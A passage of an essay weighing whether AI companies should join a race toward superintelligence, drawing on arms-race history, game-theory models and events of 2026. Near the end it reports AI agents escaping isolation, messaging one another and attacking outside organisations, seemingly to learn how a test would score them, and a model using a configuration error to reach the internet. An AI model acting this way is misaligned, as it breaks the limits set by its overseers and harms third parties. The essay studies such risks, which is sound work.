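Someone who accepts this might think that almost any gamble is worthwhile, because everyone will die anyway if the objections to a clever scheme are correct. Yudkowsky replies that a person who assumes the objections are wrong for this reason is no longer planning for the real world. They have made a convenient assumption because the alternative is unbearable, and they will probably make another when the next problem appears. He expects that if humanity survives, it will be because people kept working on the problem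 as it really was and were ready to use unexpected good luck.

A company's plan can easily depend on several such assumptions. It may need to stay near the front, resist commercial pressure, find safety methods that work and persuade its rivals to adopt them. If each has a 70 per cent chance and they are independent, the chance of all four is only 24 per cent. If the ten-point safety advantage in the base case appears only when all four come true, the expected advantage falls to 2.4 points and Q rises to 27.6 per cent. With the open future still worth 0.95, the threshold rises from 60 per cent to (0.95 − 0.724) / (0.95 − 0.70), or about 90 per cent.

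People who expect doom still have something to lose. Suppose humanity has a 5 per cent chance of survival and someone proposes a desperate act that would destroy that chance if it failed. The act would need more than a 5 per cent chance of success to be worth trying. Even if failure only halved the chance of survival, the act would need to succeed more than 2.6 per cent of the time. People who break laws or deceive the public can reduce the chance of survival in this way, because they make it harder for others to cooperate later.

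Yudkowsky does not count how often desperate acts have worked, so "usually fail" is a judgement based on experience and general reasoning. That judgement is also more convincing about sabotage than about starting an AI company, because starting a company is legal and the company can abandon its plan if its assumptions prove false. For such a company, his warning is mainly a reason to write down those assumptions and check them.

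Yudkowsky's argument is practical, and better evidence could defeat it. He allows that an extreme act could be justified if it would save the world, but doubts that anyone will find one. Williams's objection would remain even if George knew exactly what his rival would do. Häggström's would remain even if a company could prove that its estimate of the risk was correct, because the company still wouldn't have asked anyone's permission.

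### Which objections forbid taking part?

Only an absolute rule forbids taking part whatever the probabilities. Immanuel Kant held that we may not lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. Most people find this too strict, but Gardiner suggests that they might hesitate if preventing a great evil meant killing their own grandmother. Someone who holds an absolute rule against gambling with humanity has to refuse, even if refusing makes catastrophe more likely. I don't find such a rule convincing here, because it could require a company to let everyone die when it could probably have saved them by taking a small risk itself.

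Williams's objection depends more on a person's own commitments. It applies to George because opposing these weapons matters deeply to him, but it doesn't apply in the same way to a chemist who has never thought about them. An engineer who has spent years trying to prevent an AI catastrophe may reasonably refuse to work on the most dangerous systems, as some scientists refused to continue working on the atomic bomb. This doesn't show that a government should forbid a less committed engineer from doing the work.

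Häggström's demand amounts to a prohibition for now, since no company has the consent of anything close to a majority of the world. A company that accepts the demand would have to stop until it got that consent. A company that thinks this is impossible should at least support a vote or a treaty that could overrule its decisions, and should promise in advance to obey the result.

A company could start to meet the conditions in Gardiner's argument immediately. It would have to work seriously for the better options it says are unavailable, avoid making the race worse, and accept a share of the losses if its gamble harms people. Because compensation after an extinction is impossible, it would have to meet most of this last obligation beforehand, for example by slowing down or giving up some profit to make an agreement to stop more likely.

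## How past claims of inevitability turned out

Anyone who takes part because they expect others to go ahead is forecasting what rivals will do, and rivals often work in secret. Governments and scientists made such forecasts about atomic bombs, hydrogen bombs and biological weapons, and we now know roughly what their rivals were doing at the time.

### The German atomic bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, prepared with the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the previous winter. Einstein and Szilard thought Germany was interested because it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and because Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a physicist and the son of a senior German official, worked at the Berlin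 institute that was repeating American work on uranium.

This was thin evidence, but the fear was reasonable. Germany had some of the world's best nuclear physicists, and it started a uranium project that year. If Hitler had been the only leader with an atomic bomb, he might have won the war, so even a small chance of a German bomb justified finding out whether anyone could build one.

In 1942 the German army concluded that an atomic bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war. German scientists continued a much smaller effort to build a reactor, but never got one to sustain a chain reaction. The US Army set up the Manhattan Project, its programme to build the bomb, in the summer of 1942. For almost the whole project, the Americans were therefore racing to build a bomb before Germany, which had already stopped trying to build one.

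The Alsos mission, an American intelligence team, followed the Allied armies across Europe to look for the German atomic bomb project. It was not until November 1944 that its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, went through von Weizsäcker's papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near having one.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to the Manhattan Project from Britain, had joined only to deter a German bomb. In a passage quoted in the blog post *leaving manhatten project* (2005), he says he never envisaged using the weapon, even against Germany. He explains in *Joseph Rotblat* that he had doubts early on but stayed because the Germans might have found a shortcut. By late 1944, according to his own telling in *Rotblat Account*, he reasoned that the Germans were unlikely to build a bomb first if it was taking the Americans so long. When he learned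 that the Germans had given up, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once the German failure was clear.

Rotblat changed his estimate when the evidence changed. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Germany has a serious bomb project. Suppose also that investigators have a 20 per cent chance of finding no sign of a project if there is one, and a 95 per cent chance if there isn't. If they find no sign, the estimate should fall to about 17 per cent.

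The project continued because people had found other reasons for it. Rotblat's colleagues most often told him they wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and a few agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had said over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory, made Rotblat promise not to tell anybody why he was leaving, so his colleagues never had to respond to his reasons.

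This is a warning to anyone who joins a race intending to leave if it turns out to be unnecessary. One scientist left, but the project continued without him. It also helped the Soviet Union, a rival that nobody had mentioned in 1939. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb, which they copied for their first test in August 1949.

### The hydrogen bomb

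At the end of the war, most American atomic scientists expected a Soviet bomb in four or five years. It took four years and six weeks. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that nearly everyone in Washington was still astonished. He explains that they had forgotten the estimate or never heard it, and thought of the Soviet Union as technologically backward.

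Some scientists and officials, led by the physicist Edward Teller, wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which would use nuclear fusion and might be a thousand times as powerful as an atomic bomb. They argued that the Soviets would build one sooner or later, and that without one the United States would be a second-class power at best.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, asked its General Advisory Committee for advice. Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October 1949 under their chairman, Robert Oppenheimer, and all eight opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, although they thought a concerted attempt had a better than even chance of success within five years. Six wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite all countries to pledge not to develop it,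 and thought the United States would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

The committee also considered what would happen if the Soviets went ahead regardless. It argued that an American Super would not deter them from building their own, and that the large American stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective as a Super in reprisal. Its advice therefore didn't require *a*, the probability that others go ahead if we abstain, to be low.

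President Harry Truman rejected the advice against developing the hydrogen bomb early in 1950. The Soviet Union began its own high-priority programme at about the same time, so Edward Teller and others who favoured building the bomb were right about Soviet intentions. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and carried on.

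York asked what the United States would have lost by waiting in that case. He assumed that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint and that the United States would have improved its atomic bombs in the meantime. It would then have started a crash programme in August 1953, when the Soviets tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. That bomb was probably smaller than the biggest American atomic bomb. His dates for the first true superbomb are as follows.

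| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| Most probable result of waiting | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| Worst plausible result of waiting | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

York thinks the Soviets would probably have taken longer without the American test of 1952, which showed them that a much better design existed. The test's radioactive fallout may also have given them clues about how the design worked.

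Even in the worst plausible case, the United States would have been about five months behind. That gap would have made little difference, because turning a successful test into a large stock of weapons takes much longer. York thought waiting would have had much less than an even chance of leading to an agreement, but that an agreement was worth a small risk. If the benefit of avoiding such bombs was ten times the harm from the delay, for example, any chance above one in ten justified waiting.

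One weakness of the reconstruction is that Teller and Stanislaw Ulam might have found the working design much later without a test that the United States added because of the first Soviet bomb. They found the design in 1951, during the calculations for that test. York replies that by 1953 American scientists would have had faster computers and results from smaller fusion experiments. This is plausible, but nobody can check it.

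On this evidence, *a* was close to 1, but the case for the crash programme was still poor. A forecast that a rival will go ahead supports taking part only if going without would do serious harm, and the atomic stockpile kept that harm small. Neither government tested the forecast. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, no representative of either government asked the other whether there was an alternative, and until late in the process only a few Americans knew there was anything to debate.

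### The Soviet biological weapons programme

President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned such weapons, and the Soviet Union signed it. The convention had no inspection system. Soon afterwards, Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research, and expanded their weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The programme's work included anthrax, plague and smallpox.

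In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

The Soviets cheated on the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, and by more than most people expected. This is the best historical reason to distrust a ban on superintelligence that relies on promises. But it doesn't show that the United States should have kept its own programme. American anthrax would not have protected anyone from Soviet anthrax, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. More laboratories would also have raised the chance of an accident like the one in Sverdlovsk.

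The comparison with AI fails here. If a rival's superintelligence could disable every other country's defences, a country that had abstained would have no comparable fallback, and misjudging the rival would do far more harm.

The people whom American restraint might have influenced also didn't believe it was real. Ken Alibek, who was deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same work until he visited their old sites in 1991. Restraint that a rival can't see doesn't lower *a*.

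### Technologies that people left alone

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, has collected cases in which people had reasons to develop a technology and mostly held back. Human cloning is one example. Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and nearly thirty years later there is still no confirmed human clone. Many countries banned the practice, but the United States has no federal ban, and the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005. People who said in 1997 that somebody was bound to clone a human have so far been wrong, even though no treaty prevents it.

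Gene editing is a less clear-cut case, because one scientist did go ahead but the rush that people feared did not follow. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules the next year, and the work resumed. The pause was closer to a slowdown than a ban, and it worked among academics who knew one another and could do other research while they waited.

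These cases refute the general claim that people always build whatever they can. They are weaker evidence about AI, because most of the differences make AI harder to stop. A cloned child would not give any government a military advantage or earn any company much money. Most people find cloning repugnant, whereas ChatGPT has more than 760 million weekly users, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. A ban on human cloning also forbids an easily identified act, but AI developers move towards superintelligence in small steps, and customers pay for each one.

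### The pauses of 2026

Several AI companies paused work in 2026, mostly after accidents with their own models, which gave their rivals a chance to show what they would do in response. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. At the end of that month, Anthropic wrote that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

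In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so the pause lasted at most eleven days. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

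Reuters also reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests. This shows that a company will give up sales when its own tests go badly. It is weaker evidence of restraint in development, since a company can keep using a model it doesn't sell.

American rivals do not seem to have sped up to exploit this. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Amodei and Altman both say their companies slowed internal development in recent months. But each company had its own safety problems, so we can't tell whether either would have paused just because the other did. Eleven days is also too short a test, because a rival needs months to train and release a new model.

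Chinese advisers rejected slowing AI development. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount", although he would restrict systems that could rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace and called for compulsory accident reporting. In the state newspaper Global Times, Qi (2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*) quotes Chinese experts who saw the American calls for a slowdown as another way to contain China.

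Yet the Chinese companies did not catch up. In September one estimate had put openly available models, many of them Chinese, three to six months behind the best models. By late November the gap might have been growing to nine months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. On an index that combines many tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, though part of the difference came from a change in how the index works. The Chinese companies seem to have fallen behind mainly because of tighter American rules on renting out advanced chips and better defences against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). They lacked the means to go faster, so their falling behind doesn't show what they would do if they had the means.

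### How much a slowdown would give away

The pauses were small compared with the American lead. If Chinese models are six and a half months behind, as 80,000 Hours reports, an eleven-day pause uses up about 6 per cent of that lead. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in training its next model uses up about a fifth. Both figures assume that Chinese developers keep working at the same speed.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese AI would slow down too. Chinese companies learn from American models through distillation, buy training data more cheaply once it is no longer new, and copy methods that others have already proved. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of six or seven. The estimate starts from the leading American companies having about 16 times as much computing power. On past trends,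 that alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, and distillation seems to cut that lead by about half.

If that is right, and American companies released their models six months later, Chinese companies would also have to wait six months longer for new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or on using AI for AI research would reduce the American lead more, though according to ChinaTalk the Americans would probably still be ahead. These are rough estimates from little data, and the figure for distillation relies heavily on experiments by one Chinese company, DeepSeek. But they suggest the same effect that York found in the hydrogen bomb programme, where a leader who says that the followers are right behind may be partly responsible for their speed.

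### The agreements of 2026

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on superintelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord had no firm dates until 3 December, when *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) reported that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and had committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

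None of this limits how capable a model may be or how fast a company may build it. If the companies meet the deadlines, their auditors could make a later promise to slow down easier to check. The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" is weaker evidence, because it shows what some staff want but doesn't commit any company to anything.

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 11 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were setting up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He also expected them to share methods for testing models before release.

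The presidents then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

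By December the status of the dialogue was unclear. The Free Press Journal, relaying the South China Morning Post, reported that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* said the presidents were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, with their dispute over AI chips unresolved.

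Neither government has promised to build less, so these talks give little reason to lower *a* yet. A working channel for incidents could still matter, because officials who talk regularly can at least ask what the other side plans to do. Oppenheimer's committee had to guess what the Soviets would do.

### Why rivals look closer than they are

People usually know much more about their own project than about a rival's, and they tend to fill the gap with what they fear. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down. She reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer. She thinks Americans mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole picture.

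China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to use the extra power for computing. Several prominent researchers have moved back to China, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

Forecasters also tend to suffer less for overestimating a rival than for underestimating one. An official who misses a foreign weapons programme may lose a war and will be blamed, while one who imagines a programme gets a larger budget. AI companies and their allies can cite the threat from China to oppose regulation they dislike. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, has said that a moratorium would make the country lose its lead. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that "every month counts" when the lead is only six to nine months. Both may be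 sincere. But anyone who thinks slowing down is too dangerous with a short lead and unnecessary with a long one will oppose it whatever the size of the lead.

The best protection is to decide in advance what would change the estimate. A company that justifies its work by what a rival is doing could write down which findings about the rival would make it stop, and ask outsiders to look for them. Rivals can help by revealing more about themselves. OpenAI has begun to publish how its models' perplexity changes over time, although it considers the figures commercially sensitive. If its competitors did the same, each company would have to guess less about the others.

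However, lowering every estimate of *a* would be a mistake. American officials underestimated the Soviet Union in 1949, and Western governments missed most of its biological weapons programme for more than fifteen years. Warnings deserve more doubt when they come from people who want to build the thing they are warning about.

### Why the cases give no base rate

Four past cases are too few to show whether *a* is above or below the base-case threshold of 60 per cent. The Soviet Union built both hydrogen bombs and biological weapons, but Germany gave up its bomb and nobody has cloned a human, so others went ahead in two of the four cases. Even if these cases were independent and picked at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 7 to 93 per cent.

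The four cases were not picked at random. Historians write far more about famous arms races than about projects that several governments considered and dropped, and if a race had ended in human extinction, no one would have survived to record it. Two of the four cases also involve the same secretive government. The count depends, too, on what counts as going ahead, since Germany started a uranium project but never got close to a bomb.

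The biggest problem is that *a* applies only if we abstain, and countries that feared a rival have seldom abstained. The United States built both the atomic and the hydrogen bomb, so we can only reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't. It did give up biological weapons, and the Soviet Union went ahead with them anyway. That is the only clear case, and biological weapons differ from AI in most of the ways that matter. An estimate for AI therefore has to come mainly from evidence about the particular rivals: whether they want superintelligence, whether they have the chips to build it without copying the leader, and whether they could tell that the leader had stopped.

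## Whether taking part has made the danger smaller

The case for taking part holds only if Q, the risk when a company joins the race, is lower than R, the risk when it leaves the race to its rivals. Companies that join usually defend this claim by describing how careful they are, but Q also depends on how their rivals respond.

### Three effects of a careful entrant

A careful company can lower the risk by building safer systems than its rivals would have, and by developing safety methods that rivals copy. It can also raise the risk by making its rivals hurry.

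Suppose that R is 30 per cent and that only the first superintelligence matters. A new company has a one-in-four chance of building it, and its version would carry a risk of 10 per cent. Its entry reduces the total risk to 25 per cent. If rivals copy enough of its methods to cut the risk from their own systems to 26 per cent, the total falls to 22 per cent. But if the extra competition then adds 4 points to everyone's risk, the total rises to 26 per cent, and the company should take part only if the others are more than 84 per cent likely to go ahead. If competition adds 8 points instead, Q equals R, so the company has not reduced the risk, although its own systems are still much safer than anyone else's.

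This example assumes that the company's system replaces a rival's. If several companies build superintelligence and any of them could cause the catastrophe, the newcomer adds its own risk to the existing risk. If the rivals together carry a 30 per cent risk and the newcomer an independent 5 per cent, the total is 33.5 per cent. The case for taking part then depends on rivals copying the newcomer's methods, or on its systems being able to protect people from the rivals' systems.

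### How competitors trade safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

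A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Each of n teams then has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a rival, so it gains ε × s × e/µ. It also loses ε/n, because its AI is now more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

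s = µ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, they choose complete safety.

When µ is 1, a team that drops every precaution can make up for the largest possible gap in capability. For this case, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
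| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the danger because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own AI unsafe. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Extra teams can then help, because the winner is probably a strong team that didn't need to take risks with safety. Halving the enmity reduces the danger in every row. The largest fall, from 50 per cent to zero, is for two teams when nobody's capability is known.

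Knowledge of capabilities raises the danger because teams that know they are weak take risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close takes risks to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, capped at 1. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.6, the risk is 40 per cent. If a new team then enters only 0.1 behind the leader, the risk rises to 90 per cent, even though the newcomer doesn't win.

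*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* revises this result. Learning about rivals is dangerous when it shows teams that the race is close, but teams that learn they are far apart compete less.

All the teams in the model are equally willing to cut corners, but we can add one that always chooses complete safety. Suppose it joins two others, with e at 1 and nobody's capability known. It would win less than 4 per cent of the time. The other two would lower their safety from 0.50 to 0.48, and the risk would stay at almost exactly 50 per cent. If the third team were as willing to cut corners as the others, the risk would rise to 67 per cent. To reduce the danger here, a careful team would also have to be more capable than its rivals, which is why careful companies want to be in the lead.

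### How much one more company speeds up the rest

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe caused by any company destroys what all of them hope to gain, but a company that arrives early has a better chance of winning the main commercial prize. Each company therefore considers all the benefit it gets from speed but only part of the danger it creates.

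The model starts from a scenario in which three companies race and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. With two companies the chance would be 53 per cent, and with four or five, 81 per cent. The period in which AI comes to surpass human scientists shrinks from nearly 28 months with two companies to 18 with three and less than 15 with four. In the model, adding companies doesn't change the total danger at a given speed, so the whole increase comes from working faster. Gan cautions that the figures are illustrative and do not estimate the effect of adding a real company.

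A company can also enter and then hold back. In the model, if one of the three companies cut its capability research almost to nothing, the other two would reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the risk would fall from 75 to 57 per cent. Applying the same limit to all three would reduce the risk to 6 per cent. Karnofsky expects a worse response from rivals, because he thinks some would see a pause as an opportunity. Even in the model, a modest slowdown by one company makes the others speed up if the prize is small compared with what every survivor gets.

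Copying safety methods helps less than we might hope, because companies use some of the extra safety to go faster. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and companies kept to their old speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. Because they would speed up, it would fall only to 66 per cent. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that states may also respond to safer technology by taking greater risks.

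A safer technology may make a joint slowdown harder to sustain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can each race, pause or choose a speed in between. When the danger is low enough, racing is stable, and two firms cannot keep to a permanent joint slowdown if neither is ahead. A company whose methods reduced the danger could therefore also remove its rivals' reason to slow down with it. The total risk might still fall, but by less than the company expects.

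People may not respond to danger as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Their position in the race affected their choices more than the level of risk or their own attitude to risk did. If executives behave the same way, a careful company that takes the lead may push the companies it overtakes into unsafe development. However, the experiment was far simpler than running an AI company, and its participants risked much less.

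### The same argument at OpenAI and Anthropic

In an email to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015 (reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*), Sam Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. "If it's going to happen anyway," he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran. The project's technology would belong to the world through a non-profit.

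Altman claimed that *a*, the probability that others go ahead if we abstain, was close to 1. He also implied that Q was below R, but he gives no reason in the passage to think Google would build AI less safely. He describes a difference in who would own the result.

Altman's plan included safeguards. In November 2015 he told Musk that the new laboratory's bylaws would require its board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails that OpenAI later published. But Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* shows that in June he planned to hold back a letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way, when he expected more people to support the letter. He would therefore start a competitor to Google before trying publicly to limit the competition.

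Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman first planned to raise $100 million. OpenAI says that its leaders had realised by early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, and that the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. OpenAI therefore turned to investors, who expected a return. This is a common way for Q to rise after the decision to enter, because a company that needs more money than it expected has to compete harder to get it.

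OpenAI's 2018 charter also promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. This would have reduced the number of competitors, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers of this kind. So far no company has stopped competing to help another.

Several senior OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, left and founded Anthropic in 2021. In a March 2023 safety statement, Anthropic argued that safety research needs access to the most capable models, and recognised that building them could speed up the field. It said it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers once other public models were nearly as capable.

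Holding Claude back was a sacrifice, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took most of the new market. The decision also shows that Anthropic once tried to limit the third effect, its influence on how fast other companies move. That is much harder now that Anthropic competes to have the best model, and Amodei admits that leading the field makes the whole field move faster.

OpenAI also began as an attempt to improve the race from inside, so the case for founding Anthropic depends on that attempt having at least partly failed. Anthropic's founders may have learned from that failure. But by then the race had one more strong competitor, OpenAI itself, and Anthropic added another.

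### Why the most confident founders act

This argument may succeed too often because of the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who could each take an action that affects everyone. They all want what is best for everyone, but each has to estimate whether the action would do more good than harm, and their estimates contain random errors. If each decides alone, the action goes ahead as soon as one person overestimates its value by enough.

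Suppose the action is harmful, and its true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the error in people's estimates. A single person would wrongly go ahead 16 per cent of the time. Even if nobody is selfish or biased, the chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50 per cent with four people and 58 per cent with five.

The paper assumes the value of the action doesn't depend on who takes it. AI founders claim the opposite, since each group says its own care would make the race safer. But they can make the same error when they estimate how much their care would help. Suppose five groups consider joining a race with a 30 per cent risk, and none of them would reduce it. Each thinks the others are 90 per cent likely to go ahead, and will join if it expects to bring the risk below 27.5 per cent. If their estimates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, each group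 has a 31 per cent chance of joining by mistake, and the chance that at least one does is 84 per cent. On average, the most confident of the five would expect to cut the risk by nearly 6 percentage points.

The curse also affects attempts to stop. A joint pause needs every leading company to agree, so the company that most underestimates the danger can block the pause.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their evidence, discount their own estimates, or defer to a group decision. In one of their examples, four people who cannot communicate do best if each acts only when the benefit looks at least one standard deviation above zero. A vote would also work, but choosing the voters is difficult. If only people able to take the action can vote, the vote excludes everyone who thought the action was a bad idea and never prepared for it. For example, a vote among the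 heads of AI companies would exclude researchers who decided not to start one.

They admit that history does not clearly support deferring to the group. Few of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues would probably have voted to leak the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, yet many people are glad he leaked them. Scientists and reformers have often been right to ignore a hostile majority. But others can usually oppose or undo a reformer's mistake, which they could not do after a catastrophe. Founders should therefore lower their estimate of their own safety advantage before relying on it if most informed people outside the industry disagree with them.

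### What other companies copied

The best evidence that Anthropic has reduced the risk is that eleven other companies adopted policies like its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of its kind. Williams and Freund report that these policies also served as a foundation for laws on advanced AI in California, New York and the European Union. Laws can bind companies that would not have copied Anthropic voluntarily.

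Some of the credit belongs to METR, which developed the original idea and does not compete to build AI. An organisation can therefore invent a safety practice without competing, though it probably helped that a leading company adopted this one first. The laws might also have passed anyway, in another form.

Karnofsky says the policy changed Anthropic's own behavior. He believes that without a public goal that obliged many departments to cooperate, the company would not have made its models so resistant to requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. He is unsure whether that was worth the effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence of how well these work over the long term is limited.

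OpenAI also copied Anthropic in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that after Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the access that employees have, Altman committed OpenAI to something similar. These promises lower Q only if the evaluators find problems and the companies fix them.

Outside comparisons give Anthropic a small advantage. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, for which a panel of experts graded seven companies, gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. In the December edition OpenAI had also reached a C+, which could mean that careful practices were spreading. But no company scored above a D in July for its plans to control AI that might threaten humanity's existence, the part most relevant to Q and R. The grades also cover policies and published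 evidence, and we don't know how to convert them into a difference in the chance of catastrophe.

### The accidents of 2026

The accidents of 2026 suggest that careful companies may be only slightly safer than less careful ones. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test would score them.

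Anthropic had accidents too. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Harmful software from one model ran on 15 systems. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. Hindustan Times reported that systems from several laboratories had attacked outsiders without being instructed to. It added that even Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, had accidentally launched an attack during a test.

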